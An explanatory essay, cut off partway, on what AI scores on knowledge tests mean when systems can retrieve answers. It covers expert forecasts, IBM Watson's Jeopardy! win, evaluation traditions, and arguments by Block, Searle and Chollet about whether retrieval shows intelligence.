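# AI Systems That Answer Knowledge Tests by Retrieval, and What Their Scores Mean

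## What a knowledge test measures and how a machine can answer by retrieval

A knowledge test is a set of questions with fixed, checkable answers, meant to sample what the test-taker knows across many subjects. Examples include school exams, medical licensing exams and quiz shows. Machines have taken such tests for decades. In 1961, a program named BASEBALL answered English questions about a year of American baseball from a database its makers had filled by hand. Ten years later, a program named LUNAR did the same for Moon rocks from the Apollo missions. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Today the test-taker is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can often use a search engine too.

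Much of this work is based on the idea that a machine with almost instant access to a vast store of text should answer quiz and expert questions better than any human. A high score from such a machine would be hard to interpret, because teachers and examiners developed knowledge tests for test-takers who don't have that access.

### Why the tests work for people

Human memory is limited, and filling it takes time and effort. Examiners rely on these facts to make two inferences, usually without stating them.

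One inference from a test score is how much of the whole subject the candidate knows. Suppose a subject consists of many facts, and a candidate knows a fraction *p* of them. If an examiner draws *n* questions at random, the score will be close to *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a candidate who knows 70% of the material, a hundred questions give a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The hundred questions matter mainly as evidence about the thousands that the examiner did not ask, which is also why the candidate must not see them beforehand.

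The other inference is from knowing things to being able to do things, and it relies on how people acquire knowledge. Someone who can name the active poison in a plant has usually spent months with textbooks, teachers and perhaps patients, and has learned a good deal that no short question captures. The examiner cares about that education, and the remembered fact is a by-product of it. The inference has always had exceptions, since some candidates cram and some excellent practitioners have a poor memory for names, but it holds often enough for universities and hospitals to depend on it.

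The answer to the question "What is the poisonous substance in Oleander plants?" is oleandrin. A doctor who says so from memory probably also knows that oleandrin acts on the heart much as the drug digoxin does, and has some idea of how to treat a patient who has eaten the leaves. Suppose that 90% of toxicologists and 3% of everyone else can answer from memory. A correct answer is then thirty times as likely to come from a toxicologist, and an examiner who thought there was a 50% chance that the candidate was one should now be about 97% sure. If everyone can look up the answer on a phone, and 99% of toxicologists and 95% of the others get it right, a correct answer raises the examiner's estimate only from 50% to 51%, so it is almost no evidence of the candidate's training.

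Looking up answers mainly weakens the inference from knowing to doing. The score still predicts scores on similar questions, because a person who uses a phone to look up the poison in oleander will very probably find the poison in foxglove too. But it now describes the person and the phone together. Whether that is a loss depends on what the examiner wanted to learn. Someone running a poison helpline may be right to test people with their phones.

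Schools tell students whether an exam is closed-book or open-book, and AI researchers use the same terms. A model taking a closed-book test has no access to outside text while it answers, whereas in an open-book test it can use some, whether a few supplied passages or the whole web.

### Three ways a machine can produce an answer

The crudest method is to look up a stored pair of question and answer. The program compares each new question with a table of stored questions and returns the answer attached to the closest match. For questions in the table, this is very fast and exactly as accurate as the table. For other questions it fails, sometimes oddly. A program that holds only the oleander question above might well reply "oleandrin" to somebody who asks which part of the plant is most dangerous. A lookup program could score 100% on a test whose questions it holds and close to nothing on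 new questions about the same subject. If the table contains the test, we can't even infer from the score how well the program would answer other questions on the subject.

A more capable system turns the question into a query and uses it to search documents. A component usually called the retriever ranks passages by how well they match the query, and a second component, the reader, extracts or composes an answer from the best few. The passages may come from a datastore, which is a fixed, searchable collection of text, or from the live web. In many current systems, called search agents, a single language model issues its own queries, opens pages and decides when to answer.

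A large collection helps in two ways. It states the same fact in many different wordings, so one of them is likely to resemble the question, and a correct answer that appears on many pages can outweigh an error on one. But a question that is easy to search for can still take some judgement to answer. An example is "How many species of lizard can be found in Great Britain?" The country has three native species, as well as colonies of wall lizards that people brought in from the continent. One page will give the number as three and another will give a higher number, and the reader has to notice that they are counting different things.

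Finally, a language model can answer without consulting any outside text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts its training text well. To predict the last word of a sentence about the poison in oleander, the weights must in some form carry the association between the plant and the substance. At test time, the model uses the question and its weights to compute a probability for each possible next word, and builds the answer piece by piece. What a model can state from its trained weights alone is called its parametric knowledge. When the association is faint, the same computation still produces a fluent answer, which may be false.

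Retrieval means getting an answer, or text that contains it, from a store of information instead of working it out. The stored pair and the document search both fit this definition easily, because each uses a store that one could open and inspect. The phrase "near-instant retrieval" fits the table better than a search agent, which may spend many minutes on a hard question. It is doubtful whether recall from weights counts as retrieval. It is quick and draws on text from the model's training, but the weights contain no page on oleander that anybody could take out and read.

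Retrieving an answer and working it out are hard to separate, both in models that answer from their weights and in search agents. If a test question appeared many times in the training text together with its answer, the model may reproduce that answer much as a lookup table would. If the relevant facts appeared in separate documents, and the model combines them to answer a question that nobody had written down before, the process looks much more like working something out. Both answers come from the same weights by the same kind of computation, and the answer alone does not show which process produced it. A search agent also uses its parametric knowledge to write queries, choose between conflicting pages and fill gaps, and it may search only to confirm an answer it would have given closed-book.

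An open-book score therefore seldom measures retrieval alone. The distinction between closed-book and open-book tests is still the most useful one in practice because testers control it. They can switch the search tool off and run the same questions again, although this does not separate memory from reasoning.

### The idea as a forecast

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when AI would reach a list of milestones. One milestone is very close to the idea above. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the two later surveys, gives its full wording. The machine must answer "any 'easily Googleable' factoid questions posed in natural language", and do so "better than an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)" and "having found the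 answers on the internet". Respondents saw two examples, the oleander and lizard questions. A companion milestone sets the same conditions for open-ended factual questions, such as when home insurance pays for a new roof.

The expert's internet access is the most important detail in the milestone. Both sides can search, so the comparison depends mainly on speed, reading and judgement; if only the machine could search, it would have an obvious advantage. The word "any" makes the milestone stricter still, while "easily Googleable" makes it easier by excluding questions that a quick search does not settle. Read literally, the last clause rules out answers that a model produces from its weights alone.

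In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents forecast when such a system would be feasible, not when it would exist. The survey defined a system as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build it in less than a year if it chose to. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the chance of success by certain fixed years. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The aggregate forecast is the year at which the average curve crosses 50%.

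The dates depend on the choice between these methods. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, which drew 352 respondents. Only 46 of them considered the factoid milestone, and their aggregate forecast was 7.2 years. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay that later graded the forecasts, the writer Scott Alexander instead used the median answer to the question that directly asked when the chance would reach 50%, which was five years.

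| Survey and method | Factoid questions | Open-ended factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, aggregate of both ways of asking (Grace and colleagues) | 7.2 years, or about 2023 | 9.8 years, or about 2026 |
| 2016, median date (Alexander) | 2021 | 2026 |
| 2022, median date (Alexander) | 2026.5 | 2027 |

Alexander judged that AI met both milestones in 2022. By his dates, the 2016 researchers predicted a date for the factoid milestone that was a year too early, and the 2022 researchers predicted one that was more than four years too late. By the aggregate figure, the 2016 prediction was slightly too late. Whether the 2016 group was early or late therefore depends on the method, but its prediction was close either way.

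Alexander's grading is questionable where it concerns retrieval. He credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the 2022 survey closed, with meeting five milestones, apparently including this one. But ChatGPT could not search the web at its release. It answered from its weights, whereas the milestone's wording requires finding answers on the internet. The shortened label in Alexander's table omits both that requirement and the expert's internet access. The lack of search matters less under the definition of "feasible", which required only that a laboratory be within a year of building such a system, and Microsoft connected a similar model to its Bing search engine within months. But the definition does not settle the comparison with experts. Alexander cites no trial in which specialists with a browser answered the same questions, and he acknowledges that dating such achievements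 is "hard and subjective". The milestone may well have been reached in 2022, but nobody had run the comparison it describes.

The forecasts are a weak guide to timing. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for the factoid milestone slipped by five and a half years, almost as much time as had passed. Alexander suspects that respondents were giving a number of years that sounded reasonable for a problem that seemed that hard, rather than really estimating a date. The third survey fits his suspicion fairly well. It took place in October 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old, and it kept all the old milestones, whether or not the researchers thought AI had already reached them. The 2,778 respondents, of whom roughly 250 considered each task, still placed the factoid milestone in the future, though it was the fourth soonest of 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues compared the two later surveys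 and found that the expected date was about 1.6 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with an interval from 1.1 years later to 4.3 years earlier, so there may have been no real change.

A more charitable explanation is that some respondents may have read the words "any" and "better than an expert" literally and concluded that a chatbot which sometimes invents facts had not yet passed. The surveys don't show which explanation is right. They are still useful for their wording, which specifies the conditions for both the machine and the experts more carefully than most later claims that a machine has beaten the experts.

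People who accept the forecast still disagree about what it will mean if it comes true, and they fall roughly into three groups. Some think correct answers count whatever their source. Others think retrieved answers show access to information rather than intelligence. A third group thinks test makers can write questions that retrieval does not solve, and that a high score on those would show something more. They disagree about how much retrieval adds to the score of a model that has already learned much of the same text in training, and about how often a search during the test finds the test's own questions and answers. They also disagree about whether to compare the model with a specialist who has a browser, a quiz champion who doesn't, or someone else, and about whether a high score on a knowledge test predicts useful and reliable work.

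## The view that correct answers count, whatever their source

People who think that correct answers count, whatever their source, start from cases like that of a parent whose child has just chewed an oleander leaf. The parent wants to know how dangerous the plant is and what to do. It makes no difference to the child whether the helpline remembered the answer, looked it up or worked it out, as long as the answer is right and comes in time.

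They can add that specialists already work this way. Doctors look up doses and lawyers look up cases, and most patients would think less of a doctor who refused to check an unfamiliar dose. In the AI Impacts milestone, the human expert also had internet access. If a hospital plans to buy a model with a search tool, a closed-book score describes a product it won't use. It is more sensible to test the whole system under the conditions in which people will rely on it.

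The view needs one addition, because a plain count of correct answers ignores whether a system indicates which of its answers are doubtful. Users don't have an answer key, so a system that is right 80% of the time is much more useful if it does this. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* takes this into account by deducting as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so Watson's win on the show is a good test of the view.

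### How Watson answered a clue

On *Jeopardy!* a host reads out a clue, and the first of three players to press a buzzer may answer it. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes DeepQA, the design behind IBM's player. It uses the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Richard Nixon, to explain how the system scores evidence. Its general description of the system shows how the other steps would apply to the same clue.

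Before the match, IBM loaded Watson with encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works. A program then expanded the collection by fetching web pages related to each document, cutting them into short passages and keeping the most informative ones. By match time, the store held about 200 million pages. Watson had no internet connection during play, so it retrieved from a datastore rather than acting as a search agent.

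When a clue arrived, several programs first analysed its grammar to find the word that the answer would replace, here "He", and any hint about the type of answer. "He" suggests only that the answer is a man. Many clues are more specific, but their answer types vary widely. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, so IBM couldn't just prepare a list of possible answers for each type. The analysis also split some clues in two. To name the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, Watson had to find the four countries first.

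Next, Watson turned the clue into queries for several search engines and took candidate answers from the results, such as the titles of documents and the names in passages. At this stage it was better to include many wrong candidates than to miss the right one, because no later step could add a missing answer. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. A quick filter then cut the candidates to roughly 100.

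Watson then searched again for each candidate, adding it to the query as a required word. For the pardon clue, one passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs then rated how well such evidence supported each candidate. One counted the words that the clue and passage shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another looked for long stretches of similar text. Both gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, since both names are in the sentence. A third compared grammatical structure and scored Nixon higher, because the clue was about the person who received the pardon. Other programs checked facts such as dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, the correct answer. A date check ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

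Watson then merged different names for the same answer, such as "Nixon" and "Richard Nixon", and combined their evidence. Finally, a statistical model ranked the candidates and estimated the probability that the top one was correct. IBM had trained this model on old clues with known answers to determine how much weight to give each score.

That probability determined whether Watson tried to buzz. If a clue is worth *D* dollars and the chance of being right is *c*, answering changes the score on average by *cD* − (1 − *c*)*D*, which is positive when *c* is above 50%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculated that the best threshold is somewhat lower, because staying silent gives the other players a chance to score. If a correct answer raises a player's chance of winning the game by *G*, and staying silent changes it by *N*,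 a negative number, the threshold is *G*/(2*G* − *N*). For a $1,000 clue early in a game between average players, their simulation gave *G* = 3.25% and *N* = −0.96%, which puts the threshold at about 44%. IBM normally kept Watson's threshold near 50% because the system was slightly overconfident in that range and its wrong answers often revealed the right one to its opponents.

All this took about two hours per question on a single processor. Most of the work could run in parallel, and Ferrucci and colleagues reported answers in three to five seconds on 2,500 processor cores. Welty reported about two seconds on 3,000 cores in *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*. The host took around three seconds to read an average clue, so retrieval at these speeds was only just fast enough.

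Watson is a retrieval system, since its answers came from text that IBM had stored, but Ferrucci and colleagues found that it could take the answer directly from a database for fewer than 2% of clues. David Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled a clue about a 1918 *New York Times* headline that put an exclamation mark after the "end of" something. An early version of Watson answered "a sentence". The right answer was World War I, and his team had to improve how the system used dates before it could get such clues right. Another clue concerned a man who, when he heard that searchers had found George Mallory's body, said he still thought he was first. The clue doesn't mention Mount Everest, but Watson had to find that link to reach Edmund Hillary.

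### How much of the win came from knowledge

Before putting Watson on television, IBM wanted to know whether it was good enough to compete. Ferrucci and colleagues plotted the share of clues a player answered against the player's precision, the share of those answers that were right. They drew one dot for the winner of each of nearly 2,000 past games. The dots form what they called the "Winners Cloud", where a typical champion answered 40% to 50% of the clues with 85% to 95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62% of the clues with 92% precision.

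Watson appears as a curve because IBM could vary its confidence threshold. With a higher threshold, Watson answers fewer clues but gets a larger share of them right. IBM's older question-answering system had a precision of 13% when it answered every clue. By 2010, Watson could answer 70% of clues with about 85% precision, which put its curve inside the cloud.

The plot makes Watson look better than it was. A human champion's dot counts only the clues on which that player beat two rivals to the buzzer, whereas Watson's curve is calculated as if it had no rivals. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Tesauro and colleagues later fitted a model to records of past games and estimated that the ten best players try to buzz on 85.5% of clues, with 91.5% precision. Without competition for the buzzer, these players would therefore get about 78% of all clues right, compared with about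 60% for the Watson of 2010.

IBM improved Watson before the match, which was recorded in January 2011 and aired that February. Over two games, Watson scored $77,147 against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, another of the show's greatest players. Watson had won 39 of 55 practice games against former contestants who had reached the later rounds of the show's annual tournament.

The buzzer explains much of this. Players can buzz only after the host has finished reading, and anyone who presses too early can't buzz again for half a second. Human players wait for a light that tells them they can buzz, or try to anticipate it, while Watson received an electronic signal and could press the button with a mechanical finger within about eight milliseconds. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two of the best human players all tried to buzz, Watson got in first 70%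 of the time, compared with the 33% expected if all three had equal reflexes.

One can use these estimates to calculate roughly who would answer each clue first, assuming that players decide independently whether to buzz and that Watson's advantage over one champion is proportional to its advantage over two.

| Watson's level | Equal buzzers | Watson's actual buzzer |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2010 (tries 70% of clues) | Watson 27%, each champion 36% | Watson 52%, each champion 24% |
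| Equal to the champions (tries 85.5%) | Watson 33%, each champion 33% | Watson 63%, each champion 18% |

Watson would probably have come last on these clues with its 2010 knowledge and ordinary reflexes. Its actual buzzer would have let it answer about twice as many as either opponent with that same knowledge. Watson had improved by the time of the match, but its buzzer would have given it an easy win even if its knowledge had only equaled the champions'. The result is therefore good evidence that Watson's knowledge was competitive with theirs, but weak evidence that it was greater.

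Betting also helped Watson. Some clues let players stake part of their score, and Watson calculated its stakes far more precisely than people can. In simulations, better betting and other improvements in strategy raised its chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, call the buzzers on *Jeopardy!* a gimmick for television. They quote Jennings, who agreed that the game is partly a bad video game of "light goes on, press button". They prefer quizbowl, a contest for school and college teams in which players can interrupt the question. Its questions start with obscure clues and end with easy ones, so the player who buzzes first is usually the one who knows more.

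Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, in a round where every player must answer. The category was "U.S. Cities", and players had to name a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Both human players wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered with the Canadian city of Toronto.

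A person who knew enough to consider Toronto's airports would be very unlikely to forget that the city is in Canada. Watson didn't strictly require answers to fit the category, and it gave *Jeopardy!* categories little weight because they are often puns or loose hints. The clue itself didn't mention the United States. Ferrucci and colleagues had already identified matching answers to types as a common source of serious errors.

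But Watson's confidence in Toronto was only 14%, with Chicago second at 11%, and on an ordinary clue it would not have answered. It had also bet just $947 before it saw the clue, and Tesauro and colleagues list U.S. cities among the categories where its expected accuracy was unusually low. The mistake counts against the view that Watson understood the question, but it is less of a problem for people who care only about useful answers, because a user who saw "Toronto, 14%" would have known to check. It still matters to them because people often judge from a few good answers whether to trust the next one, and that judgment is unreliable when a machine can answer hard clues and then name Toronto as a U.S. city.

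### Two purposes of question answering

Whether Watson's use of a store was fair depends on why someone asks the question. *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber, 2021) traces question-answering research to two traditions and names each after an English university town.

The Cranfield tradition began with Cyril Cleverdon, who compared ways of indexing library catalogues. In this tradition, the person asking a question doesn't know the answer and wants it, so the best system is the one that serves users best. Because testing every system on live users is expensive, researchers build a fixed collection of documents and typical queries, record which results would satisfy each query, and reuse the collection for every new system. Google and Microsoft later built large test sets in this tradition from questions that people had typed into search engines. Rodriguez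 and Boyd-Graber cite an estimate that without TREC, a series of American workshops that compares search systems, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009.

In the Manchester tradition, which includes school exams, the person asking already knows the answer and wants to learn something about whoever is answering. Alan Turing was at Manchester when he proposed his test of machine intelligence, and the British quiz *University Challenge* also came from the city.

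For the Cranfield purpose, retrieval can't be cheating, because the user wants the system to find the answer in a store. For the Manchester purpose, it may well be cheating, depending on which ability the questioner hoped to measure. Much of the argument about what scores mean comes from people who have different purposes in mind and don't say so. The purpose depends more on how a question is used than on the question itself. A worried parent might ask "What is the poisonous substance in Oleander plants?" to get the answer, while an examiner might ask it to measure an ability.

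Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber place Watson's win firmly on the Manchester side, because the writers of *Jeopardy!* clues know the answers and the show exists to find the best player. This is a problem for anyone who uses the match to argue that only correct answers matter. By Cranfield standards, IBM should have sampled the questions its future customers would ask, which would not be *Jeopardy!* clues. The match was also short, at about 122 clues. On the Manchester side, the philosopher John Searle denied that Watson had understood anything.

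To test whether Watson's ability carried over to other questions, Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM tried DeepQA on the plainer factual questions from TREC. In 2008 it answered more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly but only about 35% of the TREC questions. After a few weeks of adaptation, its TREC score passed 60%, while two older systems built for TREC stayed below 50%. When IBM repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after. The methods transferred well with adaptation, but a customer who judged the unadapted system by its quiz results would have expected too much. IBM had further trouble when it sold Watson for medical use.

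Questions from real users also make it harder to say what a correct answer is. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger give the example of someone asking what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. Google's test set accepts 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won, but the women's team won in 1998 and 2018. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber mention a user who asks when Raphael painted the *Mona Lisa*. The helpful reply is that Leonardo painted it, but that reply can't match an answer key that requires a date.

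Such cases suggest that "whatever their source" is a little too strong, even for someone who only wants to be helpful. A user who can't tell whether an answer is right can still look at where it came from. In *Building Watson*, an IBM slide talk with the same title as the 2010 paper, Boloker (2011) contrasted a search engine, which leaves people to read the documents themselves, with an expert, who gives an answer with evidence and a level of confidence. An answer is worth more when it comes with a page to check. This gives retrieval an advantage over a model's parametric knowledge, which comes without one.

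### Chatbots as cheaper access to public knowledge

If the value of an answer lies in its use, we need to know when a machine's answers are worth having. In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, a partly unfinished note, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) treats a chatbot as an easy way to reach knowledge that is already public. In the simplest version of his model, the user consults the chatbot on questions that it can answer and they can't.

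A richer version allows for questions that nobody has asked before. Each question is a list of *p* features, each either +1 or −1. Every feature has a hidden weight, and the answer is found by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. People and chatbots have both seen some questions with their answers, and they use them to infer what they can about the weights.

Suppose there are three features, and somebody has seen that the question (+1, +1, +1) has the answer 10 and that (+1, +1, −1) has the answer 4. The difference between the answers is twice the third weight, so that weight is 3 and the first two add up to 7. This person can now work out that the answer to (−1, −1, +1), which they have never seen, is −7 + 3 = −4. But they can't answer (+1, −1, +1), because that depends on the difference between the first two weights, which they can't work out from what they have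 seen.

Cunningham proves more generally that if the weights are independent and each has variance σ², the expected squared error on a new question is σ² times the squared distance between that question and the nearest combination of questions already seen. In the example, this error is zero for the first new question and 2σ² for the second. Averaged over all possible questions, the error is σ²(*p* − *r*), where *r* is the number of seen questions that aren't combinations of the others. A chatbot helps when the part of a question that is new to the user overlaps with what the chatbot has seen.

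A chatbot can be useful without storing the exact answer, as long as the question is a new combination of familiar parts. Cunningham sees this as one of two differences between a chatbot and a search engine. The other is that a chatbot saves people effort by replying directly, while a search engine sends them to a page they must read.

Cunningham uses the model to predict that novices will use chatbots more than experts do, and that experts will use them mostly outside their own field, as when a doctor asks about law. A programmer who works in Python, which has abundant public documentation, should get more help than one who works on a company's private software. If high pay mainly reflects rare knowledge, chatbots should reduce the pay of the best-paid people while making the average person better off. These are conjectures, and he offers no new data to test them.

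The model also predicts that machines should beat people on exams. Exam questions cover well-documented material, so a chatbot that has read most of it should do better than almost any human. Cunningham expects chatbots to do worse than people on rare problems and long tasks, and thinks this explains why a chatbot can pass an aptitude test for a job that it can't do.

The equations support only part of that. In them, people and chatbots reason equally well from what they have seen, and a person has an advantage only after seeing something the chatbot hasn't, such as a customer's history or the quirks of one company's software. The prediction about long tasks also assumes that chatbots are worse than people at going beyond their examples, an assumption Cunningham states but does not build into the equations. It fit the chatbots of 2025 better than it fits current systems, which are much better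 at long tasks. The prediction about private information has held up better, since neither training on public text nor searching the web can supply a fact that nobody has published.

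## The view that retrieved answers show access and not intelligence

People who hold this view object to inferring that a machine is intelligent from its correct answers, since a library also contains correct answers and nobody thinks a library is intelligent. They can still agree that a parent worried about oleander should take a correct answer from any source.

"Intelligence" has at least three meanings in this debate: having thoughts, learning new skills efficiently, and having an educated adult's range of mental abilities. A sound argument about one of these may prove little about the others.

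### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table large enough to hold a conversation. He was arguing against an idea many people took from Turing's test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By intelligence he meant thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people.

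English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour. Block imagines a large and well-funded team that lists every such conversation in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It can continue like this for an hour without giving a foolish reply.

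Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until we learn his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He accepts that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, and excludes only processing as simple as a search through a list.

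Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had arisen by accident. So the machine is unintelligent because it does so little with the list, not because other people wrote it. This objection applies less clearly to a system that has to compare conflicting pages.

The usual objection is that nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. A smaller table would hold only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge types half the sentences, that table still needs about 10<sup>750</sup> entries, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. By comparison, a language model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores about 10<sup>13</sup> bits.

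Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That seems right, but the size of the table still matters for real machines. A real machine that can converse sensibly about anything for an hour must compute its replies from something far smaller than Block's table. Similarly, a table of sums for every pair of numbers with up to ten digits needs 10<sup>20</sup> entries, whereas a program that adds digit by digit and carries takes a few lines. A machine with limited memory that always gets such sums right must have a procedure that also works for sums it has never stored.

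The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly while avoiding an explosive growth in search. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He also pointed out that simple tricks save memory too. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words such as "father" and giving stock responses, and it fooled some people for a while. A machine with a small memory therefore can't hold a complete table of answers, but it could still rely on tricks. That becomes less plausible as the questions become more varied.

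Unlike open conversation, a published knowledge test is small enough that anybody can build Block's machine for it. Three thousand questions with their answers fit into about a megabyte. His argument is therefore most useful where the questions are fixed and known in advance, because a system can then get a perfect score without thinking.

### Searle on Watson

After Watson won on *Jeopardy!*, John Searle applied an older argument of his to it in a 2011 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". In a passage that the blog post *Just FYI* quotes, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English book of instructions for manipulating them. The boxes stand for the database, the book for the program and Searle for the computer.

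John Searle imagined a man who understands no Chinese, in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in symbols that are, unknown to him, questions. By following the book, he passes back symbols that are good answers, so he seems to understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer has nothing more to go on than the man does. In his view, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy!, it manipulated symbols without understanding the questions, its answers or the fact that it had won.

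The best-known response, the systems reply, holds that Searle is only one part of the system, much like the processor in a computer, and that any understanding would belong to the whole system of man, book and boxes. Searle had already answered in 1980 that he could memorise the book and the symbols and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can respond that the memorised program might produce an understanding that Searle himself can't access.

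From there, both sides rely largely on intuition, which is a poor guide here. Block reports the philosopher William Lycan's point about a similar example. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a person's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with that person's experience. Block thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent and others are not, depending on how their internal states cause one another.

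Even if Searle is right, his argument gives little support to the view that retrieval is the problem, because it applies to every computer program. A model that proved a new theorem without any outside text would be manipulating symbols just as much as Watson was when it found the passage about Nixon's pardon. Searle's argument implies that no program's score on any test shows understanding, so it doesn't help in deciding which scores mean more than others.

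Boris Katz, a language researcher at MIT, drew a similar conclusion in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), where he said that blunders such as answering "Toronto" showed Watson was not capable of anything like human cognition. Such evidence is relevant to test scores, but it gets weaker as machines make fewer of these mistakes.

### Skill that knowledge and practice can buy

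François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gives an argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that does single out stored knowledge. He begins with an inference we make about people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and whatever allowed them to do so would probably allow them to learn many other things. The inference fails for machines because their makers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying a vast amount of training data.

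Chollet gives the example of a program that stores situations from a video game together with good responses. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. The program can barely generalise, yet with unlimited examples it could become very good at any video game. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

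Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *v* × *s* × Σ *p* × *G* / (*B* + *E*) ]

- The average covers some chosen range of tasks, such as those that people can learn. Chollet thinks it makes no sense to measure intelligence without choosing a range.
- *v* is the value we place on a task, and *s* is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
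- The sum Σ covers the courses of training that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability *p*. A system that often fails to learn the task gets less credit.
- *B* is built-in knowledge. Take the shortest computer program that solves the task, and suppose it is 1,000 bits long. If somebody who already had the system would need only 400 more bits to write that program down, *B* is 0.6.
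- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that training offers, as a share of the same 1,000 bits. Repetition counts only for a learner that still needs it.
- *G* is the difficulty of generalising. It is the share of the solution that is still missing for somebody who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles every training example perfectly. If the test only repeats the training examples, *G* is zero.

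Suppose that two systems learn the same task equally well and that *G* is 0.2 for both. One starts with 60% of the solution and gets another 20% from training, so its ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The other starts with 10% and gets 30% from training, so its ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. By this measure, the second system is twice as intelligent on the task, although both would score the same on a test of skill. A program that already holds every answer in a table does not need to generalise, so its *G* is zero and its perfect score adds nothing to its intelligence.

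Nobody can calculate these values for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and accepts that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as one sign of it.

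A more serious objection is that human skill also depends on experience. A toxicologist has studied for years, with a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. If experience disqualifies a machine, it should disqualify people as well. Chollet's formula partly addresses this objection because it measures how much skill each learner, human or machine, gains from its experience. He recommends making comparisons fair by using tests that assume only what people seem to know from birth about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry.

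But he doesn't count innate methods of learning as a head start, as he does innate knowledge, because to him they are the intelligence that the test should measure. He admits that the boundary between methods and knowledge is subjective, and it is especially unclear for a language model. Training on text teaches the model facts about oleander, but it may also teach general ways of learning from a few examples. The formula doesn't specify how to count these general methods. The model looks rather unintelligent if they count as built-in knowledge along with the facts, and much better if they count as part of the learner, as they do for people.

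### Search as a cover for weak memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly that retrieval can hide a poor memory. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a leading theory of human mental abilities to divide those abilities into ten areas, each worth ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

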